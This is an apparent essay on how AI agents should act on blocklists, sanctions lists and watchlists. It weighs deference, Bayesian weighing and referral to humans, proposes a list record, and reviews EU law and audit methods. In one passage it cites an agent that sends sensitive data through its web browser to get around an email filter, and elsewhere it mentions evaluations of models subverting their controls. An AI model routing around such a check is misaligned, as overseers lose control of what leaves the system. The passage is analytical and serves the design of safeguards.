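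People on a list are often neither customers of the company that uses it nor users of its agent. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose business. The threat of lost business is a reasonable check on an annoying chatbot, but it does little for a baker who never chose the payments company and may not know which one refused the money.

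The 2026 version goes further by including care among its five values, which includes attending to the circumstances of people affected by the model's work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). However, OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling side effects from root level, which nobody can override, to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment that it makes no practical difference. Still, some of the baker's protection now depends on a rule that other people can override.

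OpenAI also forbids some uses of its models altogether, including persecution, mass surveillance and "targeted or scaled exclusion". Taken literally, the last phrase would cover most blocklists, since sanctions screening excludes particular people and banks do it on a large scale. OpenAI presumably means something narrower, such as shutting a minority out of public services, but the wording doesn't make that distinction clear.

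Anthropic's constitution gives more guidance. Claude should consider whether people gained their power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. It should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. These tests apply fairly well to lists. The Treasury publishes its sanctions list and a listed person can sue, although judges defer to the government. A secret file on protesters would do much worse. But the tests set no threshold, so it is unclear how badly a list must do before an agent should refuse to use it.

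These rules leave other practical questions open, such as whether an agent should tell people it has blocked them, or what it should do when the list is unavailable. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't explicitly address. That is true, but OpenAI could add an example about a doubtful entry on a lawful list. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and this one would be harder.

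### Defer, weigh or refer

There are three main positions on what the payments company's agent should do with an entry that looks wrong. The bakery is a good test of each because its entry is simply out of date. As a politically disputed example, suppose a foreign judge is on a government sanctions list that the company must obey, and the agent finds press reports in which former officials call the listing retaliation for a court ruling.

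An agent that defers to a list treats every entry as the decision of an accountable authority and carries it out. The curator may have evidence that the agent can't see, including classified files, and unlike the agent, the curator answers to courts, regulators or customers. Deference also means that everyone on the list gets the same treatment whichever agent handles the payment. It is hard to exploit, whereas fraudsters would write web pages to persuade an agent to disregard an entry if that could work.

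This works well for the judge because officials made the decision deliberately, they know about the objections, and a court can review it. It works badly for the bakery. The curator meant to block some fraudsters and has never decided anything about the baker, so there is no decision to defer to.

An agent that weighs treats a match as one piece of evidence, as a bank's analyst does when a name matches but the date of birth doesn't. It can do this for every entry, every time, which no human team could, and it can help people who would never have complained. The reasoning follows Bayes' rule:

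odds that the entry is right = earlier odds × (chance of the new evidence if it is right ÷ chance if it is wrong)

Suppose 95% of entries are right, so the odds that a given entry is right are 19 to 1. The agent then finds records showing that the address has a new owner with a food hygiene certificate. If such records turn up for 2% of addresses that fraudsters still control and 80% of those that have passed to someone else, the odds fall to 19 × 0.02 ÷ 0.8, or 0.475. The entry now has a 32% chance of being right, and the agent might reasonably pay the baker.

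Fraudsters can fake a change of owner, though. If they learned what evidence convinces the agent and half of them produced it, the same calculation would give a 92% chance that the entry was right, and an agent still using the 2% figure would pay them.

The calculation hardly helps in the judge's case, because critics would probably call the listing retaliation whether or not the judge met the legal criteria, and the best evidence is in a government file. Much of the dispute is also about whether the criteria are just, which a probability can't settle. An agent that overruled the entry anyway would be acting on its own politics instead of the government's.

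An agent that refers normally carries out the list, but pauses and asks a person when an entry conflicts with something it can see. This keeps the decision with the list's owner and can lead to a lasting correction instead of a single exception. If the company has 2,000 matches a month and 4% show a conflict, the agent will make 80 referrals, about four each working day. At ten minutes each, they would take around 13 hours a month. Referring every match would take 333 hours and soon cause the approval fatigue that affects users of coding agents.

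In the bakery case, the agent holds the payment and sends the ownership records to the fraud team, which can check them and remove the entry. In the judge's case, the agent complies with the sanctions because the name, date of birth and office all match, and the critics dispute the decision rather than any fact the agent can check. If a court had suspended the sanctions, as one briefly did for Francesca Albanese, the agent would have a conflict to report.

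Referral fails if the message goes to the wrong person. The analyst's note about the school in Minab never reached the officers who needed it, and the police in Plymouth had no power to correct a Los Angeles entry. A pause can also do harm, for example if it holds up someone's wages. A specification should therefore require a deadline and, if nobody replies by then, the outcome that is easier to reverse, such as holding a payment or not launching a missile strike. Referral also misses errors the agent can't detect, such as a shop's false report of theft.

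Referral still seems the best default. Weighing helps the agent decide which entries to refer, and deference is right when the disagreement is about policy. None of the three is adequate for a list whose purpose is persecution. The agent should refuse to use such a list, since referring doubts to its owner would be pointless.

### Would this give developers too much power?

A serious objection to letting an agent overrule a lawful list is that it moves power to the company that trained the agent. The Treasury is accountable to Congress and the courts, however weakly, while a model that declined to enforce sanctions on a judge would be controlled by OpenAI or Anthropic. Thousands of banks might use the same model, so one change in its training could in effect take a person off the list across a whole country, without a hearing or published reasons. Governments would then have a strong reason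 to pressure the developer, and list capture would happen there instead.

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It worried that if models chose which instructions to obey, OpenAI would end up ruling on moral questions.

The objection is very strong against an agent that acts on its own judgment of disputed designations, but much weaker against one that refers them for review, because the list's owner still decides. The developer keeps some influence, since training affects which conflicts the agent notices. A model that questioned entries about one political side far more often than the other could wear down the staff who handle referrals. The list's owner can reduce this risk by specifying when the agent should refer an entry and by logging every referral so that an auditor can look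 for a pattern.

Complete obedience to a list also shifts power to whoever controls it. Anthropic argues in the constitution that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's cooperation, and that replacing those people with AI could remove a check. An old-fashioned blacklist likewise depended on clerks and guards, some of whom would delay enforcing it. That safeguard was unreliable, since it could protect a clerk's guilty friends as easily as an innocent stranger, but a system that enforces every entry within seconds removes it.

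Open refusal in extreme cases could replace some of it. An agent that quietly skips entries it dislikes would be far worse, because the list's owner would not know there was anything to correct.

### A record to accompany a list

An agent that has only the names on a list can't tell whether an entry fits the list's criteria. The record below is a proposal, not an existing standard. Part of it adapts a method from *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) for labelling industrial data.

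The proposal covers AI agents that label the sensors in buildings. If an agent labels a mixed-air sensor as measuring discharge air, a monitoring system may send a technician to repair a working heating coil, and the error spreads when someone copies the labels to other units. Under the proposal, an agent has to cite evidence for each label, a named reviewer can contest the label before it takes effect, and nobody can overwrite the history. Every term in the agents' glossary would also have an owner, a version, a scope and a source. The examples illustrate the method but don't show that it reduces errors, so its value for lists is untested.

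Northmere Hospitals, an invented group, uses an AI agent to offer shifts to agency nurses and keeps a list of nurses the agent should not book.

| Field | Northmere's list (invented) |
|---|---|
| Owner | Director of nursing; the duty staffing manager can correct entries at any hour |
| Purpose | To protect patients from nurses who are not currently fit to practise |
| Criteria | Registration lapsed or suspended, or a serious safety incident at Northmere; never complaints about pay, union activity or refused shifts |
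| Evidence standard | A dated copy of the public register, or a written finding by two senior nurses who have heard the nurse's account |
| Version | 41, issued 1 December 2026; earlier versions kept |
| Review date | Registration entries every night; incident entries every 90 days |
| Expiry | After six months an entry no longer blocks a booking, but a manager must approve it |
| Permitted actions | Withhold a new offer, or refer to the manager; the agent may not cancel a shift that has started, add names or share the list |
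| Redress | Written reasons within two working days; a decision within five by someone who did not make the entry |
| If the list is unavailable | Use the last copy for 24 hours, then have a manager approve every booking |

Suppose a nurse pays her registration fee late, and her registration lapses on 30 November. Northmere lists her the next day. Her registration is restored on 3 December, but that night's check fails. On 4 December the agent sees that the register contradicts the entry and asks the duty manager, who removes her from the list. If the agent stores the list's version number with each decision, as Akhtar and Freeman propose for their glossary, the manager can also find the shifts she missed because of the stale entry.

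Expiry needs care because some old entries are right. If a nurse who seriously harmed a patient became bookable after six months because nobody had renewed the entry, the list would fail at its purpose. Requiring a manager's approval prevents this without making the block permanent. The provision for an unavailable list matters because either default can cause harm. If an agent treats no answer as "not listed", an outage admits everybody. If it treats everybody as listed, it blocks people it should admit, as email servers blocked legitimate senders when they relied on the dead blocklists.

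Northmere's software has to enforce the permitted actions as well. A rule against cancelling a shift is of little use if it covers only the booking system and the agent can still cancel by emailing the ward. McCann describes a similar gap, in which a filter checks an agent's emails for sensitive data, so the agent sends the data through its web browser instead.

A bank can't set its own expiry date for a government's sanctions list, but it could still fill in the record. For entries under the American terrorism order, it would have to write that no review is scheduled and that there is no deadline for deciding a petition. That would at least help an agent and its supervisors judge how much to trust an entry from 2009.

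A curator acting in bad faith could fill in every field and call the purpose public safety, but the record would still give outsiders written criteria to compare with the entries. Northmere's criteria exclude union activity, for example, which would make it harder to justify listing a strike organiser.

### What EU law adds

If Northmere were in the European Union, two laws would address many of the same issues. The EU's AI Act classes many systems that recruit people or allocate work as high-risk. Under Article 10, developers of these systems must use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for its purpose. They must also manage how they clean the data, which would include filtering it with a word list. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, so it would not directly cover a general web corpus like C4.

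Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to ensure that its input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that they control it. The Act defines input data as data from which a system produces an output, which seems to include a list that an agent consults. Northmere writes its own list, so it would have to check it, but a bank doesn't control the entries on a government's sanctions list.

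Unlike Article 10, this duty doesn't mention errors. A regulator could argue that an outdated entry is no longer relevant, but the wording doesn't clearly require deployers to keep a list correct. The Act's safeguard for remote face recognition has a similar limit. In most cases, two people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. They would confirm that the person is the one on the list but not check whether the entry is correct, so the safeguard would not have helped Danielle Horan.

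None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date covers uses such as recruitment, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a military target list.

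The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it is often more useful for people on a list. It requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Someone who disputes an entry's accuracy can generally have the organisation stop using the entry while it checks. If the organisation then corrects or deletes the entry, it must tell everyone it sent the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. That duty addresses the outdated copies that caused trouble in the stolen-car and terrorist-watchlist cases. Police forces come under a separate directive with more exceptions.

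Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are based on explicit consent, necessary for a contract, or authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, it must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

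The EU's Court of Justice extended this protection in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what it held on her, it gave her a score but withheld the details of how it was calculated as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could say it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

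*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution when an AI system acts. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a company can't always rely on that separation to avoid responsibility. A firm that sells match scores to banks may be making the decision itself if the banks nearly always refuse the customers it flags, so an arrangement like TransUnion's "potential match" alerts could come under Article 22 in Europe.

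The judgment is less clearly helpful to someone whose entry is wrong. Article 22 covers only automated decisions, and a person often writes a list entry, whereas SCHUFA's software calculated the score. If Northmere's two senior nurses wrongly blamed a nurse for an incident, their finding would not be automated, although the agent's refusal to offer her a shift might be. She could ask for a human review of that refusal under Article 22, but the reviewer would need to examine the finding itself, because checking her name against the list would only confirm that she was on it.

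## How to audit a list that an AI system acts on

A nurse who challenges her own entry on Northmere's list may get it corrected, but her case doesn't show how many other entries are wrong. Finding that out takes an audit, in which someone other than the curator checks the list as a whole. Most of the work is ordinary statistics and clerical comparison, and government auditors have already tried several of the tests.

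### What model evaluations leave out

Huyut tested models that clear sanctions alerts, using copies of the British and European Union lists from 4 November 2026. The experiment needed fixed lists so that others could repeat it. But a bank keeps loading new versions, and it learns nothing from a pass on the November copy about a name that a government adds by mistake in December.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that testing a model on a benchmark can miss failures in how an organisation collects data or connects the parts of a system. It sorts audits of working systems into six kinds, following a report by NIST, the US standards agency. Auditing a list would fit best under "operational" audits, for which the paper's examples are data collection, logging and uptime. A list could do well on all three and still contain the wrong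 people.

The outside evaluators now working with AI companies mostly study the models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems as the subjects of its programme. All four areas in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concern whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses misalignment risks from agents that AI developers use internally.

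A review of safeguards could cover a blocklist of websites, but none of these stated subjects is a list that a customer's agent consults at work. That is reasonable, since the evaluators are looking for dangerous models and OpenAI can't correct a bank's sanctions list. But a bank shouldn't read a favourable report on a model as an opinion on the bank's own lists. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model.

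### Checking entries against their evidence

The basic test is to draw entries at random, ask for the evidence behind each one, and decide whether it met the list's criteria and still does. If a share p of n entries turns out to be wrong, the 95% interval for the whole list is roughly:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

In 2007, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General tested 105 terrorist watchlist records and found that 38% were faulty. For this sample, the formula gives a margin of about nine percentage points, so the interval runs from 29% to 47%. This only illustrates the method, because the sample was not random, and even a random one would have covered only the kind of record sampled.

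When errors are rare, a random sample may contain none. If a share q of entries is wrong, the chance that n random entries are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 1% of entries wrong, an auditor needs to check 299 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. That number is nearly the same for a list of 17,000 names as for one of 1.8 million. A small sample with no errors proves little. By the same formula, the 15 clean No Fly records from 2007 are compatible with an error rate as high as 18%.

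Random samples are also poor at finding the few entries that cause most of the harm. A random sample of 299 entries from the blocklist behind the RefinedWeb corpus would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the wrongly listed domains that the corpus's builders found by starting with the sites that had lost the most pages. For the watchlist, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Data Accuracy and Timeliness* similarly suggests automatically reviewing any record after a set number of encounters, whether or not the traveller was the person listed. Such a rule would have caught Rite Aid's Bronx entry within weeks. The results of these targeted checks need to stay separate from those of the random sample, because entries with many matches are not typical.

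Some checks can cover every entry. According to Newsday, Justice Department auditors found that 35% of 68,669 suspected terrorist identities involved cases that the FBI had not classified as terrorism. Some of those people may have belonged on the list and had their cases misclassified, so the 35% is the share of entries to review, not an error rate. Finding these entries takes a database query, whereas reading the evidence takes hours per entry.

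Auditors should also have two people check some entries separately. When the 2007 team watched the screening centre's analysts, some analysts were reading all the documents behind a record and others were reading only a summary.

### Searching for omissions

A sample from a list can't show what is missing from it, so the auditor needs a separate source of people or things that belong there. In 2007 the auditors searched the watchlist for 49 known terrorists, including 17 from the FBI's Most Wanted list and four from news reports, and found all 49. This was a very easy test, because famous names are the least likely to be missing. For the 2009 audit, auditors used a harder test, starting from 216 FBI investigations and checking whether agents had nominated the subjects on time.

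A fair outside sample also gives an estimate of how many names are missing. Suppose the nursing regulator picks 40 suspended nurses at random from the agencies Northmere uses, and 30 of them are on Northmere's list. The list then covers about 75% of the nurses it should. If it has 60 correct entries for suspended nurses, about 80 nurses belong on it and about 20 are missing. This method will underestimate the number of missing names if the two sources copy from each other, as child safety organisations do when they share image hashes.

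### Measuring age and time to removal

An auditor needs to know when each entry was last reviewed and, if an entry became wrong, how long it stayed on the list afterwards. The review dates also need checking. *How reliable and useful is Cabell's Blacklist?* (2020), a study of a commercial list of academic journals suspected of deceptive practices, found 103 journals with no review date and 18 whose date did not match the version of the criteria the company had applied. An entry with no date should count as unreviewed, because leaving it out would make the list look better than it is.

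False dates are harder to spot than missing ones. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026) used a registry of cryptocurrency sanctions, thefts and similar events. Of the 68 events in one test, 28 had the registry's default date, 1 January 2020. After the researchers audited the dates, the median interval they measured on one blockchain rose from 308 days to 648.

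Average time to removal can mislead too, because it leaves out the entries that nobody has removed. If ten entries go out of date, and the curator removes five after 20 days and leaves the other five for more than a year, the average is 20 days. Reporting the share of problems still open after 30, 90 and 365 days is better. In 2007 the auditors sampled 51 queries about faulty watchlist records, which had been open for 80 days on average and in one case for 329. Over about four months, the number of unresolved queries rose from 177 to 2,514.

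An audit should time each correction until the last system stops acting on the entry. The review of the No Fly List in 2006 and 2007 led to 27,498 changes, but the counterterrorism centre and the airlines could process only 500 to 1,000 a day, so the batch needed four to eight weeks. The screening centre had also held the changes back until the review was nearly complete, so a person it had already decided to remove could have stayed on the list for up to nine months.

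### Comparing copies with the source

In March 2007 the screening centre was running two versions of its database that should have been identical. One had 689,631 records and the other 689,613. This surprised the chief information officer, but the technical staff already knew that the counts sometimes differed. Ten days later, staff found that one version lacked five of the other's records and had 33 that the other lacked. The totals then differed by only 28, although 38 records appeared in only one version. The totals would have matched if each version had lacked the same number of records, so an auditor has to compare the records one by one.

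The contents of the records also need to be compared. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General describes a person who had two records on the list, only one of which warned that he was armed and dangerous.

The auditor can also add a harmless dummy entry at the source, delete it, and time how long each change takes to reach every copy. Email blocklists already have permanent test entries that could serve part of this purpose. The auditor should also make changes in quick succession to check that they take effect in the right order. One request to delete a watchlist record got stuck in a queue in December 2006. The counterterrorism centre nominated the same person again in February, and two weeks later the old request went through and took him off the list for about a month.

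### Swapping the list while keeping the model

The next test takes a set of past cases and runs them through the same model, m, and the same rule, r, with two versions of the list. The auditor picks out every case x for which:

r(m(x, old list)) ≠ r(m(x, new list))

If only the list has changed, it caused the difference. But language models can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor should first run the old list twice to see how many cases change by chance.

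Suppose a bank replays 200,000 payments, and the new list blocks 420 that the old one allowed and allows 60 that the old one blocked. The total number of blocked payments rises by only 360, although 480 decisions changed. Customers with Arabic names made 8% of all the payments but 55% of the newly blocked ones. The auditor can use this disparity to decide which entries to read first, but it doesn't prove the update is wrong, since a government may have just sanctioned a network of companies in Iraq.

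*Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) describes a comparison of this kind. Researchers checked one set of internet users' traffic in June 2025 against three free blocklists, all meant to stop only security threats. Of the site names that users looked up and at least one list would have blocked, three were on both the first and second lists, 27 on both the second and third, and none on both the first and third. An organisation that switched lists would therefore block almost entirely different sites, even with the same software and users. We can't tell from this comparison which list is best, because all three may be accurate but miss most of what the others catch.

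An organisation can run a replay only if it has kept its old lists and enough detail about each case. The Metropolitan Police could not run one, because it deletes its face recognition lists after use.

### Tracking who nominates and who gets removed

Capture is hard to see in a single entry, but it may show up in the pattern of nominations and removals. For each person or office that nominates entries, the auditor can count how many a later review upheld. Akhtar and Freeman suggest using stored corrections in a similar way, to see which AI agent's arguments human reviewers reject most often. If a shop chain finds that 2% of its entries are unsupported, but nine of one guard's 30 are, someone should talk to the guard, who may have a grudge or may have had no training.

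To audit removals, the auditor can have a reviewer judge a sample of petitions without seeing the petitioner's name, nationality or political connections, then compare those judgements with the curator's decisions. If well-connected people came off the list much more often than the blind reviewer thought they should, that is good evidence of capture. The method works best for little-known petitioners, because nearly all reviewers would recognise a file about someone as prominent as the president of Colombia, even with those details removed.

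### Why complaint counts mislead

Complaints are the easiest evidence to collect about a list and usually the first that a curator offers. Between January 2005 and February 2007, the screening centre received 438 complaints about a watchlist that had grown to nearly 690,000 records. A low count is weak evidence that a secret list is accurate, because most people on it don't know that they have anything to complain about.

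A list with more errors can draw fewer complaints if the people on it don't know they are listed. For example, a list of 10,000 people might have 100 wrong entries. If its operator tells everyone on it, and half of those wrongly listed complain, there will be 50 complaints. Another list of the same size might have 1,000 wrong entries but draw only 20 complaints, because its operator tells nobody and only 2% of those wrongly listed work it out and complain. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar fault in data on automated driving, where a count of events means little unless we know how many opportunities there were for them to happen.

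Complaints are still useful leads. The screening centre also looked into 76 cases without a formal complaint, for example after a newspaper story. In 32 of them the person was on the watchlist, and the centre changed or removed half of those records (16). That is close to the 45% for formal complaints, which suggests that people who complain may not be so unusual, although people who get into the newspapers are not very typical either.

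### Criteria, secret evidence and independence

An auditor could check every name on a list of strike organisers and find no errors, but that wouldn't show whether anyone should keep such a list. Sampling measures only how well the entries fit the criteria. Vadlamani and colleagues discuss a comparable dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often, and its developer replied that it met a different definition of fairness. Both were right by their own definitions, so a larger sample would not have settled the argument. Legislators and courts have to judge the criteria, but the auditor can help by printing them beside the error rate and reporting when they are too vague to rule out any entry.

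Secret evidence limits what the public can learn even from a good audit. The 2007 report gives the number of mismatches in its sample, 54, but blacks out which details did not match. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) handles this better. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers can discount the conclusions accordingly. An auditor of a secret list should insist on the same right before starting.

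The auditor also needs to be independent of the curator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had weaker terms. It discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing. An unused veto can still affect a review, because the auditor knows about it while writing.

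Auditors can also get less access than they were promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised. Having the audited company pay for the audit also creates risks, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) devotes an appendix to them. An inspector general avoids some of these problems. The one who audited the watchlist belongs to the same department as the FBI but still published findings that embarrassed it.

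### Algorithm registers and hazard analysis

An algorithm register is a public catalogue of the automated systems that a government uses. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies the register of an unnamed Dutch city. It examines one of the register's 18 current systems, Avola, which applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on who qualifies. Avola is not a list, but it relies on records that other people keep, much as a system that acts on a list does.

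The register recorded that the city had assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but did not include the findings. The researchers obtained the rights assessment, which showed that the city did not track error rates. According to the assessment, errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", though it is unclear how anyone could know this without an error rate.

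The researchers then used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from industrial safety. The analyst names the losses to prevent, maps who controls what and who reports back to whom, looks for actions that would be unsafe in bad conditions, and works out how those actions could lead to a loss. Six people from the city, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups helped fill in the map. In one scenario, a citizen's record is out of date, the caseworker trusts Avola's advice and the citizen loses benefits. The citizen's complaint goes back to the same caseworker, and since nobody reviews the complaints as a group, the city never notices a pattern.

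These are scenarios, and the researchers did not observe them happening or find evidence of rights violations. The ombudsman's staff also thought the map left out the human side. But the method can find faults that no sample of entries would contain, such as the missing link between the analyst's note about the school in Minab and the target database. For Northmere's invented list, a short version might look like this:

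| Step | Northmere's list |
|---|---|
| Losses to prevent | An unfit nurse treats patients; a fit nurse loses work |
| Control and feedback | The public register feeds the list, the list restricts the agent, and the agent refers doubts to the duty manager |
| Unsafe action | The agent withholds shifts from a nurse whose registration is valid again |
| How it could happen | The nightly check fails on a Friday without a warning, and the agent relies on the same check, so it has no doubt to refer |

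The last row suggests a simple repair, which is to raise an alarm when the check fails. A public register could publish the results of such work for real lists. For each list, it could give the name, curator, criteria, number of entries, date of the last audit and error rate, without naming anyone on the list.

### Cost and the security objection

If reading the evidence for one entry takes two hours, a sample of 299 takes about 600 hours, or 15 weeks for one person. Checking all 1.8 million records on the terrorist watchlist would take 3.6 million hours. Comparing copies and measuring ages takes little work once somebody has written the software, so an auditor can run those tests every night and check the evidence sample once a year. Correcting the errors may well take more work than the audit. In 2007 the screening centre had 34 people working on nominations and data quality and still fell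 behind, partly because the list was growing by more than 20,000 records a month.

The risk that someone who sees a secret list will leak it is a good reason not to hand out copies, but a much weaker reason to turn away an auditor who reads 299 records on the agency's premises and takes away only the totals. The risk is real. In July 2021 the Department of Homeland Security learned of an alleged exposure of more than 1.9 million watchlist records, although HSToday reports that the department's inspector general later found that its safeguards met federal standards. For encrypted lists, *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) proposes proofs that would let a privileged auditor reconstruct exactly which entries were in force at a given time.

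Some findings would help people evade a list. For example, a sanctioned person could learn which spelling to use from Huyut's result for Arabic names in Turkish spelling. An auditor can withhold such a finding until the curator fixes the weakness or a set deadline passes. Knowing the error rate for the whole list would hardly help a suspect, so there is little security reason to withhold it.
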